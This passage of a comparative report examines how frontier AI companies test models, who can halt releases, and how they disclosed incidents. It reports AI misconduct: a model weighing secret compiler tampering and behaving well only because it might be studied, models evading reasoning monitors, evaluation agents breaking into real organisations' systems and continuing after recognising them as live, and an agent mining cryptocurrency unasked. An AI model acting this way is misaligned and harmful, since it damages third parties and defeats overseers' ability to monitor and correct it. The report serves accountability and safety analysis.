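| **Number of queries** | Above the public limit, but capped | Above the public limit, but capped | Above the public limit, but capped |
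| **Payment** | Google pays, whatever the conclusions | Not stated | OpenAI offers payment; some testers decline |
| **Publication** | Google writes a summary and has the final say | Not stated; Meta summarises Apollo's findings | Testers can publish pre-release findings after OpenAI's review |
| **Finished before broad internal use** | Not stated | Yes | No |

Google's outside testers were Dreadnode, Vaultis and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. Together they covered weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Google had been less open about its previous model, Gemini 3. The commentator thezvi complained that Google had not named that model's outside testers, and argued that well-known ones could at least have confirmed the basic facts on the day of release.

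Meta named eight organisations that helped to test its model. Apollo looked at loss of control and whether the model could tell that it was in a test, while Irregular tested its hacking ability. Scale AI checked whether it resisted harmful requests, and Handshake AI tried to break its safeguards. Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design worked on biology, which included helping Meta to design experiments and interpret the results. That help is useful, but an organisation that helped to design an experiment is not well placed to judge independently whether it was the right one.

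Scale AI's independence is even more doubtful. Meta bought 49% of the company for $14.3 billion in June 2025, according to *Meta's Post-Llama Era Begins*. Scale AI's tests may still be good, but outsiders should not count them as independent checks. The same concern applies, to a lesser extent, to PropensityBench, which Scale AI's researchers helped develop.

Meta's access terms were better than Google's. Switching off filters removes the protection around a model, but the model may still refuse a task because of its training, and a tester then has to work out whether it is refusing or is unable to do the task. This is much less of a problem with a helpful-only model. Google did offer one protection that testers value, which is that it does not record their questions or the model's answers unless they agree, so it can't use a tester's private questions to prepare the next model.

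Two to three weeks is enough time to run existing tests, but probably not enough to develop new ones for an unfamiliar ability or to run a laboratory trial with people.

Google checks testers' independence and says that payment never depends on their conclusions. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a company that wants to test the next Gemini still has a reason not to embarrass Google. The bigger problem is that when only Google can describe the findings, readers can't tell whether it left out a serious warning. OpenAI also reviews what testers write about the period before release, but some testers have published their own reports, and METR said that this review had not changed its conclusions.

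Argon, a more recent Google model, went through one further check. Google said it was taking part in the American government's voluntary process for access to models before release, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. A government tester has less reason to worry about its next contract, but it may keep its findings secret, as government testers sometimes do with OpenAI's models.

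After release, companies can pay members of the public to find flaws. Google's programme is open to almost anyone and pays up to $20,000, with the highest rewards for making its main products take harmful actions on their own. Meta pays up to $30,000, but its rules cover privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data. In its summary, the institute praises Meta's programme for covering catastrophic risks, but the institute's detailed description does not support this. xAI's programme explicitly excludes the model's behaviour and AI safety. The institute found no public programme at Alibaba.

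### What the tests leave out

None of the nine companies reported a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the institute assessed. These trials compare people with and without the model, and are the most direct way to find out whether it helps people who lack expertise.

Google has come closer to this than the other large companies in the table. Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomised trial in which novices did physical laboratory work related to a biological threat, with help from AI models including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, coordinated and partly funded the trial. Google used preliminary results in its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro. But a trial of an older model can't rule out that a stronger one gives much more help.

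These trials are slow and expensive, and a company may release a new model before the results are in. That is a good reason not to run one for every small update, but a weaker reason to run none on a major new model, especially when the company cites the gap between written tests and laboratory work as a source of uncertainty.

The institute also found no independent review of any company's own safety evaluations. External testers run new tests, whereas a reviewer would examine the tests the company had already run, the raw results and the reasoning behind the decision. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a reviewer could have checked whether leaving out two research tasks mattered and whether the late changes to the model were minor. Meta came closest among the large companies because its biology consultants helped to validate some results, but the institute did not count this as an independent review.

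The third gap is use inside the company. The institute limited its comparison of dangerous-capability tests to public releases because companies disclose too little about internal releases. The Indian Express reported that when Google announced its Argon model, the company's engineers were already using it for daily work such as debugging and moving large amounts of code. In a demonstration, a team of Argon agents found and applied changes to memory use across Google's data centres. An error or act of sabotage there could do serious damage before any customer had access to the model.

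### What the newer reports changed

Google introduced Argon on September 30, 2026, and at first gave it only to a group of trusted cyber defenders. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's approach to the model's safety on October 13. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also came out in October, so the defenders got the model before the public could read the report.

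At 217 pages, it is far more substantial than the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The weapons chapter has separate sections on the threat scenarios, the critical level, the new tracked level, outside testing and whether the model deliberately underperformed. Another chapter describes how Google monitors the model and prevents it from acting against its developers' wishes, which begins to address the gap on internal use. But outside testing is not a review of Google's own tests, and the weapons chapter has no section on an uplift trial, so the first two gaps probably remain.

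Google could not rule out that Argon had reached several of its thresholds. This is more cautious than its conclusion about Gemini 3.1 Pro and weapons, although Argon is a stronger model. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator thezvi welcomed the report's length but found many scores impossible to interpret. He also accused Google of changing which older models it compared Argon with so that Argon always came out ahead, most clearly on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). If he is right, the longer report makes Google's tests easier to examine but does not make all its claims more reliable.

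Meta's report on Muse Spark 1.1 includes an appendix on sample sizes and confidence intervals, which show how much a score might vary by chance. This would help with the problem of small test sets. The report also describes interviews with the model about its training, before and during deployment. These are weak evidence about safety, since a model's account of itself may be wrong. Neither this report nor Google's report on Argon covers its company's most capable model, because Meta later released Muse Wonder and Google later released Gemini 4 Carbon.

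The most serious new problem is that models may be able to tell when they are being tested. thezvi reports that Argon is much more aware of this than earlier Gemini models. In one test, it considered secretly tampering with a compiler, a program that turns code into working software. It decided against this because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". It behaved well, but for a reason that would not apply if it thought nobody was studying it.

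Developers can sometimes detect test awareness by reading the model's written reasoning, as Google could here. Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but the model can often avoid this monitoring when it has a reason to. It then does worse on hard tasks. thezvi found evidence both that test awareness had changed Argon's results and that it had not.

OpenAI has tried to make its tests harder for models to recognise by having a new model continue real coding sessions from inside the company. The model faces the kind of work it will do after release, but a simulator provides the responses from its software tools. If the simulator makes an obvious mistake, the model may notice that the work isn't real.

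## Who inside each company can stop a release

A worrying test result stops a release only if someone with the authority to stop it is willing to do so. The executives who approve releases are often under pressure to ship, so it matters a lot whether anyone else can overrule them. Most of the companies explain how their staff prepare a decision, but they are much vaguer about what happens if the staff and the executives disagree.

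### Who approves a release

| Company | Who gives final approval | Framework version |
|---|---|---|
| Google | "The appropriate governance function" | April 2026 |
| Meta | Chief AI Officer | April 2026 |
| Microsoft | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | February 2025 |
| Amazon | Senior leaders | February 2025 |
| xAI | No person or body named | August 2025 |
| Anthropic (comparator) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | May 2025 |
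| OpenAI (comparator) | Company leadership, advised by a safety group | April 2025 |

At Google, staff test the model and estimate the remaining risk, with help from outside experts if needed. An unnamed "governance function" then decides whether that risk is acceptable, both for external releases and for high-risk internal use. Google DeepMind describes its governance structure in three sentences. It mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures", but doesn't say who settles an escalated dispute.

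In version 2.0 of its framework, Google named three internal councils that might approve the response to an alert: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. Google could choose among them. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company applied the framework, according to a comparison of 2025 frameworks by the Future of Life Institute. Google's change log for version 3.1 lists a description of its governance structure as an addition, but readers now learn less about who decides than they did in early 2025.

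The framework may omit the names because companies often reorganise their committees and may not want to revise a public document each time. But without them, it is hard to judge how independent the decision is. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body at Google could halt a deployment independently of executive leadership, and recommended an executive risk officer and an independent audit. The change of leadership in August adds to the uncertainty, because the framework does not show whether Demis Hassabis, as DeepMind's chair, still has a say in releases.

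Meta gives much more detail. Its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk first rate the model's risk without safeguards, which determines how much protection it needs. Once the safeguards are in place, the research and product teams review the remaining risk, sometimes with reviewers from other disciplines. The Chief AI Officer or the director can then ask for more tests, demand better safeguards or approve the release.

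The most natural reading of Meta's framework is that the director can hold a model back for more work but can't release it alone. That passage, read alone, would let the director approve a model without the Chief AI Officer, but Meta requires the Chief AI Officer's approval elsewhere in the framework. Meta gives the director no explicit veto, so if the director thought a model was too dangerous and the Chief AI Officer disagreed, the Chief AI Officer's decision would probably stand.

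Meta's Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, also runs the lab that builds the models. He supervises the director and must make sure the director has enough people, money and computing power. This gives the director a powerful ally when they agree, but leaves the director dependent on Wang when they disagree about whether to block one of his launches. Meta also requires a risk review before every launch, and an internal governance team periodically checks how the company manages risk. These checks might catch a skipped step but seem less likely to overturn Wang's judgement of how dangerous a model is.

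Even so, Meta's rules are clearer than in 2025, when the company left the decision to a leadership team without saying who was on it.

Microsoft's first framework required staff to send the test results and a recommendation to the responsible executives. Microsoft placed the process under internal audit and board oversight, but gave neither a vote on individual models. Amazon requires senior leaders to approve the safeguards for a model that reaches a threshold. Fairly senior people make the decision at both companies, but it is less clear whether they are independent of the team that built the model.

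In August 2025, xAI assigned "risk owners" to deal with particular risks, but the Future of Life Institute found no body responsible for overseeing them and no explanation of how xAI reached a decision to deploy. xAI also wrote that the expected benefits of a model might outweigh a risk found by a particular benchmark. That can be true, but xAI's newer framework still leaves that judgement to the company. Alibaba has no framework and has not published any process for deciding on a release.

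### What reaches the board

A board of directors could be a useful check, because most directors don't run the AI programme. In Meta's framework, the board oversees the company's compliance with product rules and regulations, which is very different from deciding whether to release a particular model.

In August 2026, Zuckerberg promised that Meta would give an independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each release meets them, Axios reported. Reporter.gr's *Πέντε πράγματα που πρέπει να γνωρίζετε για το μανιφέστο του Ζάγκερμπεγκ* describes this board as Meta's own board of directors, and relays his view that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how superintelligence develops. He wants other companies to adopt similar arrangements. Wang also supports independent oversight of launch criteria, according to Asianet Newsable's *META’s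 Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*, although it would limit his own authority.

The board's power to approve the criteria is more valuable than its power to review releases, because a board that sets strict criteria in advance doesn't have to argue about each launch under commercial pressure. According to the essay, as quoted by the Cato Institute (2026), the board reviews "whether each model release adheres to the criteria". This gives it a veto only if it reviews models before launch and can refuse them. A later review would only let it criticise a decision that Meta has already made.

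Directors would also need their own source of information. If Wang's staff choose the tests, run them and write the summary, the board will usually see a model that appears to meet the criteria. An outside evaluator who reported directly to the board would help, as would a right for the Director of Alignment and Risk to meet directors without Wang present. A more basic limit is that Meta remains under its founder's control, as Khaosod English's *What did Mark Zuckerberg said in his 6,500-word AI manifesto?* (2026) points out.

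In September 2026, Google, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord that includes internal controls, outside audits and board-level scrutiny. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary, though the White House was considering making it binding. Board-level scrutiny can mean anything from a yearly presentation to a vote on each model, so whether a board can stop a release depends on the specific powers its company gives it.

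### Who controls the votes

Shareholders elect directors, so a board's independence depends partly on who holds the votes. Fortune (2021) reported that Zuckerberg controlled about 58% of the votes at Meta that year. He and other insiders hold shares with ten votes each, while ordinary shares have one.

This structure lets a founder control a company while owning little of it. If one person holds all the ten-vote shares, and these make up a fraction *f* of the company, that person has 10*f* / (1 + 9*f*) of the votes. This is a majority when *f* exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. A 12% stake would give roughly 58% of the votes.

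Zuckerberg controls 58% of Meta's shareholder votes, so he would win a vote on slowing its AI programme even if every other shareholder voted against him. He could also replace directors who blocked a release. He is both chairman and chief executive, and in 2021 the board rejected proposals for an independent chair. The directors still have legal duties to the company, and one could embarrass him by resigning publicly, but they can't count on shareholders to back them.

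Alphabet has a similar share structure. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have together held just over half of Alphabet's votes in recent years. Neither is chief executive, so the managers and directors make most decisions. But shareholders who wanted to slow Gemini would need at least one of the founders on their side. DeepMind sought more independence within the company and negotiated with Google for years over a separate legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one.

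Elon Musk runs SpaceX and had a large majority of its votes before it bought xAI, so an xAI employee who wanted to challenge his decision would have no obvious higher authority to appeal to. At Alibaba, a partnership of senior managers has the right to nominate most of the directors, so outside shareholders have limited influence there too.

Founder control can also help with safety. Zuckerberg or Musk could hold back a profitable model for a year without much fear of losing his job. But the company's caution then depends on one person's judgement, and nobody can correct it if he is wrong.

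Microsoft and Amazon have no such controlling shareholder. Their shares carry one vote each, and even Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and executive chair, owns less than a tenth of the company. Their directors could replace a chief executive who ignored a serious danger, and shareholders could replace the directors. But most large shareholders are investment funds that want good returns, and they could just as easily turn against a chief executive who delayed a popular product. Shareholder resolutions at American companies are usually advisory, so a board need not follow one even if a majority votes for it.

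### What Anthropic and OpenAI do differently

Anthropic and OpenAI both have formal structures meant to limit commercial pressure. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether to release a model, then took their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint most of its directors. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the leadership can reject. A board committee can then reverse the leadership's decision.

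None of the large technology companies describes a comparable power to reverse a release decision in the frameworks above, unless Meta's planned board review turns out to be one. Even a formal power can fail when used. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. In a law article on these structures, Fan and Nguyen attribute the conflict partly to the awkward combination of a nonprofit and a business. They also discuss xAI, which began as a benefit corporation (a company committed to a public purpose as well as profit) but gave up that status in 2024.

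The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+, Alibaba Cloud a D- and xAI an F. These grades are a poor guide to who can stop a release, because three of the four indicators behind them concern whistleblowing and only one concerns company structure. The institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the safety group.

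### Meta's delay of Muse

Zuckerberg has cited Meta's delay of Muse as an example of a large company holding back a product for safety and security. In his September 2026 post, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), he described the delay as part of Meta's "day-to-day work".

News reports differ on what Meta delayed. ETV Bharat called Muse an advanced AI model, but The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* describes it as Meta's personal AI agent. If it was the agent, the work may have been mainly about protecting users' accounts and data rather than preventing a catastrophe. This delay was separate from the repeated delays to a service that would let developers build on Muse Spark. Miami Herald's *Mark Zuckerberg and Meta face first tough test after layoffs* reported that this service had no launch date as of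 June 3.

The delay is better evidence than a promise, because it suggests that Meta is willing to give up several months of use, and perhaps revenue, to fix problems. But Zuckerberg didn't say who had asked for the delay, what the problem was, when Meta had planned to launch or which result persuaded it to go ahead. He announced the delay while arguing that labs don't need a coordinated slowdown, so he had a reason to present an ordinary product delay as a safety decision.

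More importantly, Zuckerberg evidently supported the delay, so it is weak evidence about whether Wang, the Director of Alignment and Risk or the board could stop a product he wanted to launch. The evidence would be much stronger if one of them had refused to approve a release and the chief executive had accepted the refusal. No such case is public at any of the six companies, although a company might keep one quiet to avoid alarming customers.

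Microsoft had set up a joint safety board with OpenAI to approve the release of models such as GPT-4. In late 2022, it tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that used an early version of GPT-4, without waiting for the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to *The New York Times* in 2024. Microsoft first disputed his account and then confirmed it. The test was small and Microsoft has since changed its rules, but the public might never have heard of it if Kokotajlo had not spoken up.

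### Staff who raise concerns

Employees can sometimes stop a release indirectly by warning directors, regulators or the public. Most companies have general policies that forbid retaliation against staff who report misconduct, and some laws protect such staff whatever the company's policy. It is less clear whether employees can use these channels to report a judgement about risk, such as a belief that the biology tests were too easy, because tests that are too easy may break no law or company rule.

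Microsoft's 2025 framework said employees could report concerns about the framework through the company's existing channels, anonymously if they wished. Google's current framework mentions no such channel. xAI's 2025 framework said employees could raise concerns about imminent threats to public safety with government agencies. "Imminent" is a high bar, since many of the risks that frameworks cover would appear only months after a release.

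Meta is the only one of the five that has promised a channel specifically for reporting breaches of its AI framework. As of April 2026 it was still developing the procedure, which is also meant to cover serious dangers to the public. Employees will be able to report anonymously and get updates on what happens, and Meta promises to protect those who report in good faith. All reports will go to the internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. This is a weakness because two of those recipients could be the people a report is about. Sending a copy to an independent director would largely solve the problem.

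Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, staff can report anonymously to the board as well as to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the company rules out non-disparagement clauses that could discourage them from raising safety concerns.

A written policy is much less effective if staff have seen others suffer for speaking out. In its index, the Future of Life Institute accused Meta of enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and of "other suppression of dissent". The best-known case involves Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director. In March 2025, Meta obtained an emergency arbitration order that stopped her from promoting her memoir, *Careless People*. Meta called the book false and defamatory, and said it had dismissed her for poor performance and "toxic behavior". Her allegations were mostly about Facebook's executives and its dealings with China, not frontier models, but an employee worried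 about a model could reasonably conclude that criticising Meta in public would have serious consequences.

At Microsoft, the engineer Shane Jones found in late 2023 that he could get around the safeguards of OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 3, which Microsoft used in its own products. He said Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete a public post he had written about it. In March 2024, he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board, asking the company to withdraw its image tool until it had better safeguards. Microsoft replied that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had internal channels for them. It later blocked some of the prompts he had complained about, but kept the tool available.

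In 2020, Google managers asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google authors' names. She set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while she said it had fired her. In May 2024, about 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the lab to end its military work and create a body to prevent it in future. Google replied that it complied with its AI principles. The Future of Life Institute lists Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that have since moved away from earlier bans on military use. The letter shows that DeepMind staff could organise openly, but Google did not do what they asked.

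In November 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed an open letter criticising the speed of the company's AI development. They were mainly concerned about jobs, democracy and the climate, and asked for ordinary employees to have a say in how Amazon uses AI. Amazon responded by restating its target of net-zero emissions by 2040, which did not address that request.

The clearest case at xAI is more about loyalty than safety. Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer, resigned in February 2025. He said xAI had threatened to fire him unless he deleted a post that ranked the unreleased Grok 3 below some of OpenAI's models for coding, and that it considered the post confidential information. Many employers would object to such a post, but employees may be less willing to speak frankly about danger if their company polices even mild opinions about its models.

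Departures are even harder to interpret than disputes. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, but said that Google had acted very responsibly. Other people leave for money or a better job and never mention safety, and some may have signed agreements that prevent them from discussing it. A company may have no public disputes because its staff are satisfied or because they are afraid to speak.

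## Incidents and how each company disclosed them

In 2026, AI models from Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI broke into the systems of real organisations during security tests that should have had no connection to the internet. One outside firm, Irregular, ran the tests for all four companies, and faults in the setup let the models get online. All four companies had to decide within a few months what to tell the public, so their decisions are unusually easy to compare.

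### The break-ins during security tests

The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model looks for hidden information by exploiting weaknesses in a simulated network. According to OpenAI, its models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the real website.

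OpenAI's more serious incident, the July attack on Hugging Face, differed from the other cases because the models found their own way out of the test environment. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* draws this distinction. The attack also brought the other cases to light. After OpenAI disclosed it on July 21, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs, found six in which a Claude model had entered real systems, and described them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Irregular told the other affected companies in late July.

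| | Meta | Google | Anthropic (comparator) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Date of event** | Not in its first statement | May 2026 | From April 2026 |
| **Date of discovery** | Probably late July, when Irregular told the affected companies | July | Late July, through its own review |
| **Date of disclosure** | August 5 | September 18 | July 30 |
| **Who disclosed it** | The Information, then Meta on the same day | *The Wall Street Journal*, then Google | Anthropic |
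| **Organisations entered** | One | Three | Three |
| **Explanation** | Irregular's misconfiguration gave the model internet access | The model had unintended internet access and took real sites for part of the test | A misunderstanding with Irregular left internet access on |
| **Remedy** | An investigation and a "full retrospective" | Told the three organisations and worked with Irregular on its testing | Halted its cyber tests and began to contact the organisations |

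Google's decision to stay silent is the hardest to defend. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running list of such accidents, says Google knew about the break-ins in July. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google saw no need to announce anything because Gemini had stopped by itself in each case before doing any damage, so Google thought its safety checks had worked.

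Gemini had already got into protected systems by the time it stopped, which would count as a break-in if a human had done it, even without causing damage. Still, a model that withdraws after detecting its mistake is much less worrying than one that carries on, and Irregular says it had fixed the known faults weeks before Google spoke. Outsiders have only Google's account of how the model behaved.

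Anthropic applied a lower threshold for disclosure. According to CyberScoop, the newest of its three models also stopped once it concluded that its target was real, and Anthropic reported that incident along with the others. Of the other two models, Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were live and kept attacking, while Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was on the open internet but then concluded that it was not. One of the models published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. Google therefore had the most favourable incident to report, and it was the last to report.

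Meta's statement was prompt but gave little detail. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) cites The Information's report that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, changed something inside the other company's systems. Meta confirmed only that its model had exploited a vulnerability. Irregular said that the case involved no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". That is reassuring about the model's abilities but less so about the test, since the model could reach outside systems without having to break out of a sandbox.

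Alibaba had a similar problem earlier, in its own training environment. Its researchers reported that an experimental agent called ROME had, without being asked, opened a connection to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba Cloud's security system flagged the activity, and the team at first suspected an ordinary fault or a human intruder. The researchers described the incident in a long technical paper at the end of 2025, but most of the press did not notice until March 2026. Alibaba has no safety framework, but its researchers disclosed this embarrassing incident voluntarily.

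Amazon's incident also became public through a newspaper. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that the company's coding agent, Kiro, had contributed to a 13-hour interruption of a cloud service two months before. Amazon replied that this was user error rather than an AI failure, because an employee had given the agent too much access, and it began requiring a second person to review such changes. The incident could have been both, since an agent with too much access does damage only if it chooses a destructive action.

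Willison's list, which runs to October 10, includes no break-ins by models from xAI, Microsoft or Amazon. Those companies may have had none, or they may have run fewer tests of this kind or, unlike Anthropic, never gone back through their records.

### Harm in consumer products

Consumer products reach far more people than security tests do, and their worst failures tend to end up in court. It helps to distinguish between allegations, which nobody has yet tested, findings, which a court, regulator or outside investigator reaches from evidence, and admissions, which the company makes itself.

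In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an outside campaign group that X had previously sued, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk replied that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors. Both claims could be true, because an image can be sexualised without showing a naked person.

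A post by Grok is not an admission by xAI, because users can get the chatbot to write almost anything. Many news outlets nevertheless wrote that Grok had apologised and admitted to "lapses in safeguards". The company's actions are better evidence. On January 9, it limited image generation on X to paying users, so fewer people could make such images, but paying users still could. Five days later, it announced that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations, which are not findings of wrongdoing.

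In August 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta rulebook that allowed the company's companion chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called those passages mistakes and removed them after Reuters asked about them. In January 2026, it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version. In court filings, New Mexico's attorney general alleged that Mark Zuckerberg had rejected stricter limits that his safety staff wanted. Meta replied that the state had chosen its documents selectively.

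Those filings came from a lawsuit that New Mexico filed against Meta in 2023, when Meta's AI characters had only just been released. The case was mainly about sexual exploitation on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, a jury in the state found that Meta had misled the public about how safe its platforms were for children and set penalties of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal. The verdict is a good reason to doubt what Meta says about child safety, but weak evidence about how the company tests its AI models.

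Google's best-known cases involve another company's product. In August 2024, Google paid about $2.7 billion to license technology from Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, and to rehire its founders. Two months later, Megan Garcia sued both companies over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of the chatbots. Google said it had never designed or managed the product. In May 2025, a judge let the case against Google go ahead, but at that stage judges assume the allegations are true and decide only whether they would amount to a legal claim. Both companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. The settlement produced no public finding or admission, so it is still unclear how much responsibility Google had.

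In a lawsuit from March 2026, a father in the United States alleges that Gemini drew his adult son into a delusion that ended in suicide. Google replied that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred the man to a crisis line many times. If so, a court would have to decide whether that was enough for someone in his condition, which tests of single answers can't show.

In February 2026, Microsoft confirmed that a bug had let Copilot summarise customers' confidential emails despite settings meant to prevent this, and said it was rolling out a fix.

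### Meta's Muse agent

The newest cases involve Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026. On October 20, Meta suspended a feature for sharing conversations after researchers obtained 6,800 of them. Some contained internal company documents, according to *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* (Washenko, 2026).

A month later, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described posts in which Meta staff complained about the agent. One employee had been chatting with it about fishing, weather and tides when it added the balances of two bank accounts. He had never told it about any account, and feared that the accounts belonged to someone else. Muse reminded another employee to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that she had not knowingly let it read.

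The Signal complaint is much better supported than the one about bank balances. The Insider's *ИИ-агент Meta Muse без ведома пользователей читал их сообщения в Signal* describes how reporters reproduced the Signal problem with help from Signal's staff and the AI Now Institute, a research group. On Android phones, the agent could read incoming messages through a permission it received during setup. The reporters could not establish whether the bank balances were another customer's data or numbers the model had made up. Meta called the examples isolated, said many of them were hallucinations rather than leaks, and said it had fixed the problem.

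An invented balance would be a much smaller privacy failure than a real one, but still a bad fault in an agent that people are meant to trust with their money. If this agent is the product that Zuckerberg held back, Meta didn't catch these problems during the delay, though it may have caught others that nobody outside the company knows about.

### Why incident counts don't rank the companies

Ranking the companies by number of incidents is difficult, partly because the incidents are hard to count. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents that lists Meta's single break-in twice. One entry, *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), describes an event that caused no damage. The other, *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), describes changes to the systems of the company it broke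 into. AI wrote both summaries. *Muse Spark 1.1*, an entry in the separate AI Incident Database, dates the break-in to August 5, the day Meta confirmed it. If a list used disclosure dates for every incident, Google's May break-ins would appear under September.

A perfect list would still mislead, because companies differ in how often they test, how many of their failures they notice and how many they publish. Suppose that two imaginary companies test their models in a sealed environment where a mistake can't hurt anyone. They count every run in which the model tries to do something seriously out of bounds:

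| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Test runs | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of a serious failure in each run | 1 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 |
| Failures that happen | 20 | 5 |
| Failures that the company notices | 20 | 2 |
| Failures that it publishes | 20 | 1 |

Company A reports 20 times as many incidents as Company B, although its model is only a fifth as likely to fail on any given run. A also knows about all 20 of its failures and can work on them, while B has missed three of its five. Dividing by the number of runs makes the companies look equally safe, because each has published one incident for every 10,000 runs. To see the real difference, an outsider would need to know how many failures B missed and how many it found but didn't publish. B can't supply the first number because it doesn't know about the failures it missed.

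The real figures are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's review found roughly one break-in per 23,500 runs. The British government's AI Security Institute found a much higher rate in July, when it tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Willison quotes its report of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts. Both sets of tests included Mythos 5. But the institute used only two challenges, deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off some of the developers' protections, so the gap between the two rates reflects differences in the tests more than in the models.

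Differences in capability also distort the incident count. A weak model can't break into a company even without safeguards, so a developer that is behind its rivals may have a clean record for that reason alone. For consumer products, the number of users matters too. Reuters reports more than 10 million downloads of Muse, and at that scale even a very rare fault will affect somebody. Grok's images were visible to anyone on X, whereas a private conversation with a chatbot may become known only if a family goes to court.

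Incident counts are more useful for tracking one company over time than for comparing companies. If a company ran the same tests on each new model, reviewed the results equally carefully and published everything, a rise would be evidence of a real change in its models. A low incident rate does not excuse a serious incident. Grok should not have made sexualised images of children, however many images it made in total.

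### What can be compared

Once a company knows about an incident, it has to decide how soon to disclose it, how much to say and what to fix. These choices depend much less on how many tests it runs or how many users it has.

The fairest way to compare disclosure speed is to count from the day each company learned of its incident. Anthropic made its disclosure within nine days of OpenAI's, which had prompted Anthropic's review. OpenAI learned of its Irregular case on July 29 and published an account within about a week. If Meta learned at around the same time, it was about as fast, though it spoke publicly only on the day The Information broke the story. Google took about seven weeks. It said it saw no need for an announcement, so it would probably have stayed silent without the *Journal*'s report.

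Anthropic's earliest break-in went undiscovered for about three months and Google's for about two, longer than most of the delays in disclosure. Late discovery limits the benefit of prompt disclosure. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* reports that the affected organisations had not detected the activity, and that one of them had still not heard from Anthropic at the time of publication.

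Two days after Meta's statement, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester sent Zuckerberg a letter that in effect listed what a full account would contain (Blunt Rochester, 2026). She asked for a timeline with exact times and the instructions that the model had received. She also asked when Meta had told the other company, whether anyone had monitored the test as it ran, and whether any Meta model had done this before. Meta's first statement provided none of this information. By mid-September, Ball (2026) was complaining in *This Week In AI Docs* that Meta had promised a full retrospective but had written only fifteen words about the website that its model breached.

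Anthropic gave the fullest account. Its most useful detail was the number of runs the company had reviewed, which let readers judge how hard it had looked. Press accounts of Google's confirmation give no such figure. Anthropic's review still missed a fourth incident, which the company reported in September, after a researcher had resigned over safety concerns.

Responding to these incidents means informing the victims and fixing the test environment and the model. Google informed the three affected organisations, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, and notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. The models are harder to fix than the test environment, and Google did not think that Gemini's behaviour was a case of misalignment. Anthropic ran two newer models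 through a simulation of its worst incident and found that they took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5, but still at "concerning rates". The newer models took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true, so Anthropic was cautious about what the result implied for real systems.

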